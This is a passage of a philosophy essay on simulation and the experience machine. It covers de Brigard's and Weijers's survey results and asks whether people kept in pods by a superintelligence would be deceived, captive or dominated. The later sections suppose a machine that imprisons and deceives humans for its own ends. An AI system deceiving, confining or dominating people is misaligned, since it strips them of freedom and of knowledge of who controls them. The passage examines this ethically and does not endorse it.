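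How much people would lose in a simulation depends on who else is in it. If the machine had filled it with characters that weren't conscious, a woman might spend forty years married to one of them. Even on Chalmers's view, she would be terribly mistaken about one of the most important things in her life. People taken from the real world would also lose everyone they had left behind. A father might go on calling his daughter every Sunday without knowing that he was talking to a program.

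A simulated world also has someone to blame for its miseries, since the machine running it could have left out diseases like malaria. Schwitzgebel argues that a simulator who allowed plague and the Holocaust could not be good, and that we should therefore hope we are not simulated. Chalmers replies that this is the old problem of evil, which applies to any creator, and that believers have answers to it, such as the claim that the good in the world outweighs the bad. He suspects that any creator of our world is at best morally imperfect, but he isn't sure that finding this out would make our lives much worse, since we already know how much suffering there is.

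### Whether people would unplug

Nozick relied on what he expected readers to say. Later researchers asked people, and some asked whether they would leave the experience machine rather than enter it. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe de Brigard described a visitor who tells you that, because of a mistake, your brain has been plugged into an experience machine all your life, and asks whether you would like to go back to reality.

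De Brigard gave different groups of students different accounts of their life outside the machine. When he told them nothing about it, 46% chose to stay inside. When they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, 50% chose to stay, and when they were inmates in a maximum-security prison, 87% did.

De Brigard explains the results by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever we already have. He argues that people refuse to enter Nozick's machine, or to leave de Brigard's, because they would have to give up their present lives. He concludes that Nozick's example is no evidence that people value contact with reality. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he also mentions people's dislike of risk.

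Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, because 54% of the students who knew nothing about the life outside chose to leave the only life they remembered. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers, another philosopher, put Nozick's original question to 79 people, and only 16% said they would plug in. So 84% chose reality when they thought they were already in it, compared with about half when they thought they weren't. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different people, but it suggests that both familiarity and reality matter to people.

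Weijers also tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar by asking 82 people what a stranger called Boris should do. This time 54.5% said he should choose the machine. They may have cared less about reality when their own lives weren't at stake, or they may have wanted a stranger to be happy. Similarly, a parent might choose a safer career for a child than for herself.

Someone can care about reality and still choose to stay in the machine. A woman who believed that her husband and children were in there with her might stay for their sake, just as she might refuse to emigrate without them. In *The Matrix*, Cypher betrays his friends to the machines in return for being put back into the simulation with no memory of having left. He is tired of cold rooms and bad food, and he knows what he is giving up.

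These studies don't show how people would feel about a captor. De Brigard's visitor tells people they were connected to the machine by mistake and offers to disconnect them. A superintelligence that held people in pods would have put them there deliberately and would not offer to release them. Some people who were willing to stay in a machine they had entered by accident might want to leave one used to rule them.

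### Content, deceived and enslaved

A contented captive is not usually a slave in the sense of forced labour. The people in *The Matrix* give off heat whether or not they work, and they go to their office jobs for the same reasons as anyone else. A machine could make use of those jobs, for example by giving an engineer a problem from the outside world and letting him think it came from a client. He would then be working for the machine because it had deceived him, without any threat. But a superintelligence could probably solve such problems better itself.

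Domination fits much better, because by Pettit's definition the machine dominates everyone inside, however happy they are. They would even pass his eyeball test, since they wouldn't know there was anyone to fear. The test fails here because it depends on people knowing who has power over them.

Whether they are also captives depends on whether they could live anywhere else. In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke imagined a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a locked room with someone he has been longing to see. He wakes up delighted and doesn't want to leave, unaware that he can't. Locke says that he stays willingly but is not free to go. People in pods are in the same position, because their bodies could in principle get up and walk out. This applies both to people the machine captured and to people born in the pods, even if those born there are right about their kitchens.

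Simulated minds that have never had bodies are a harder case. They have no life outside the simulation to return to, and if nobody has lied to them about what they are, it is odd to say they have been deceived. Of the three senses of enslavement, only domination clearly applies to them.

A machine could end the deception by telling people they were in a simulation, and end the captivity by letting them leave. Judging by the answers de Brigard's students gave, about half might stay. They would be like Locke's man if his door were unlocked, but the machine would still dominate them if it could lock the door again.
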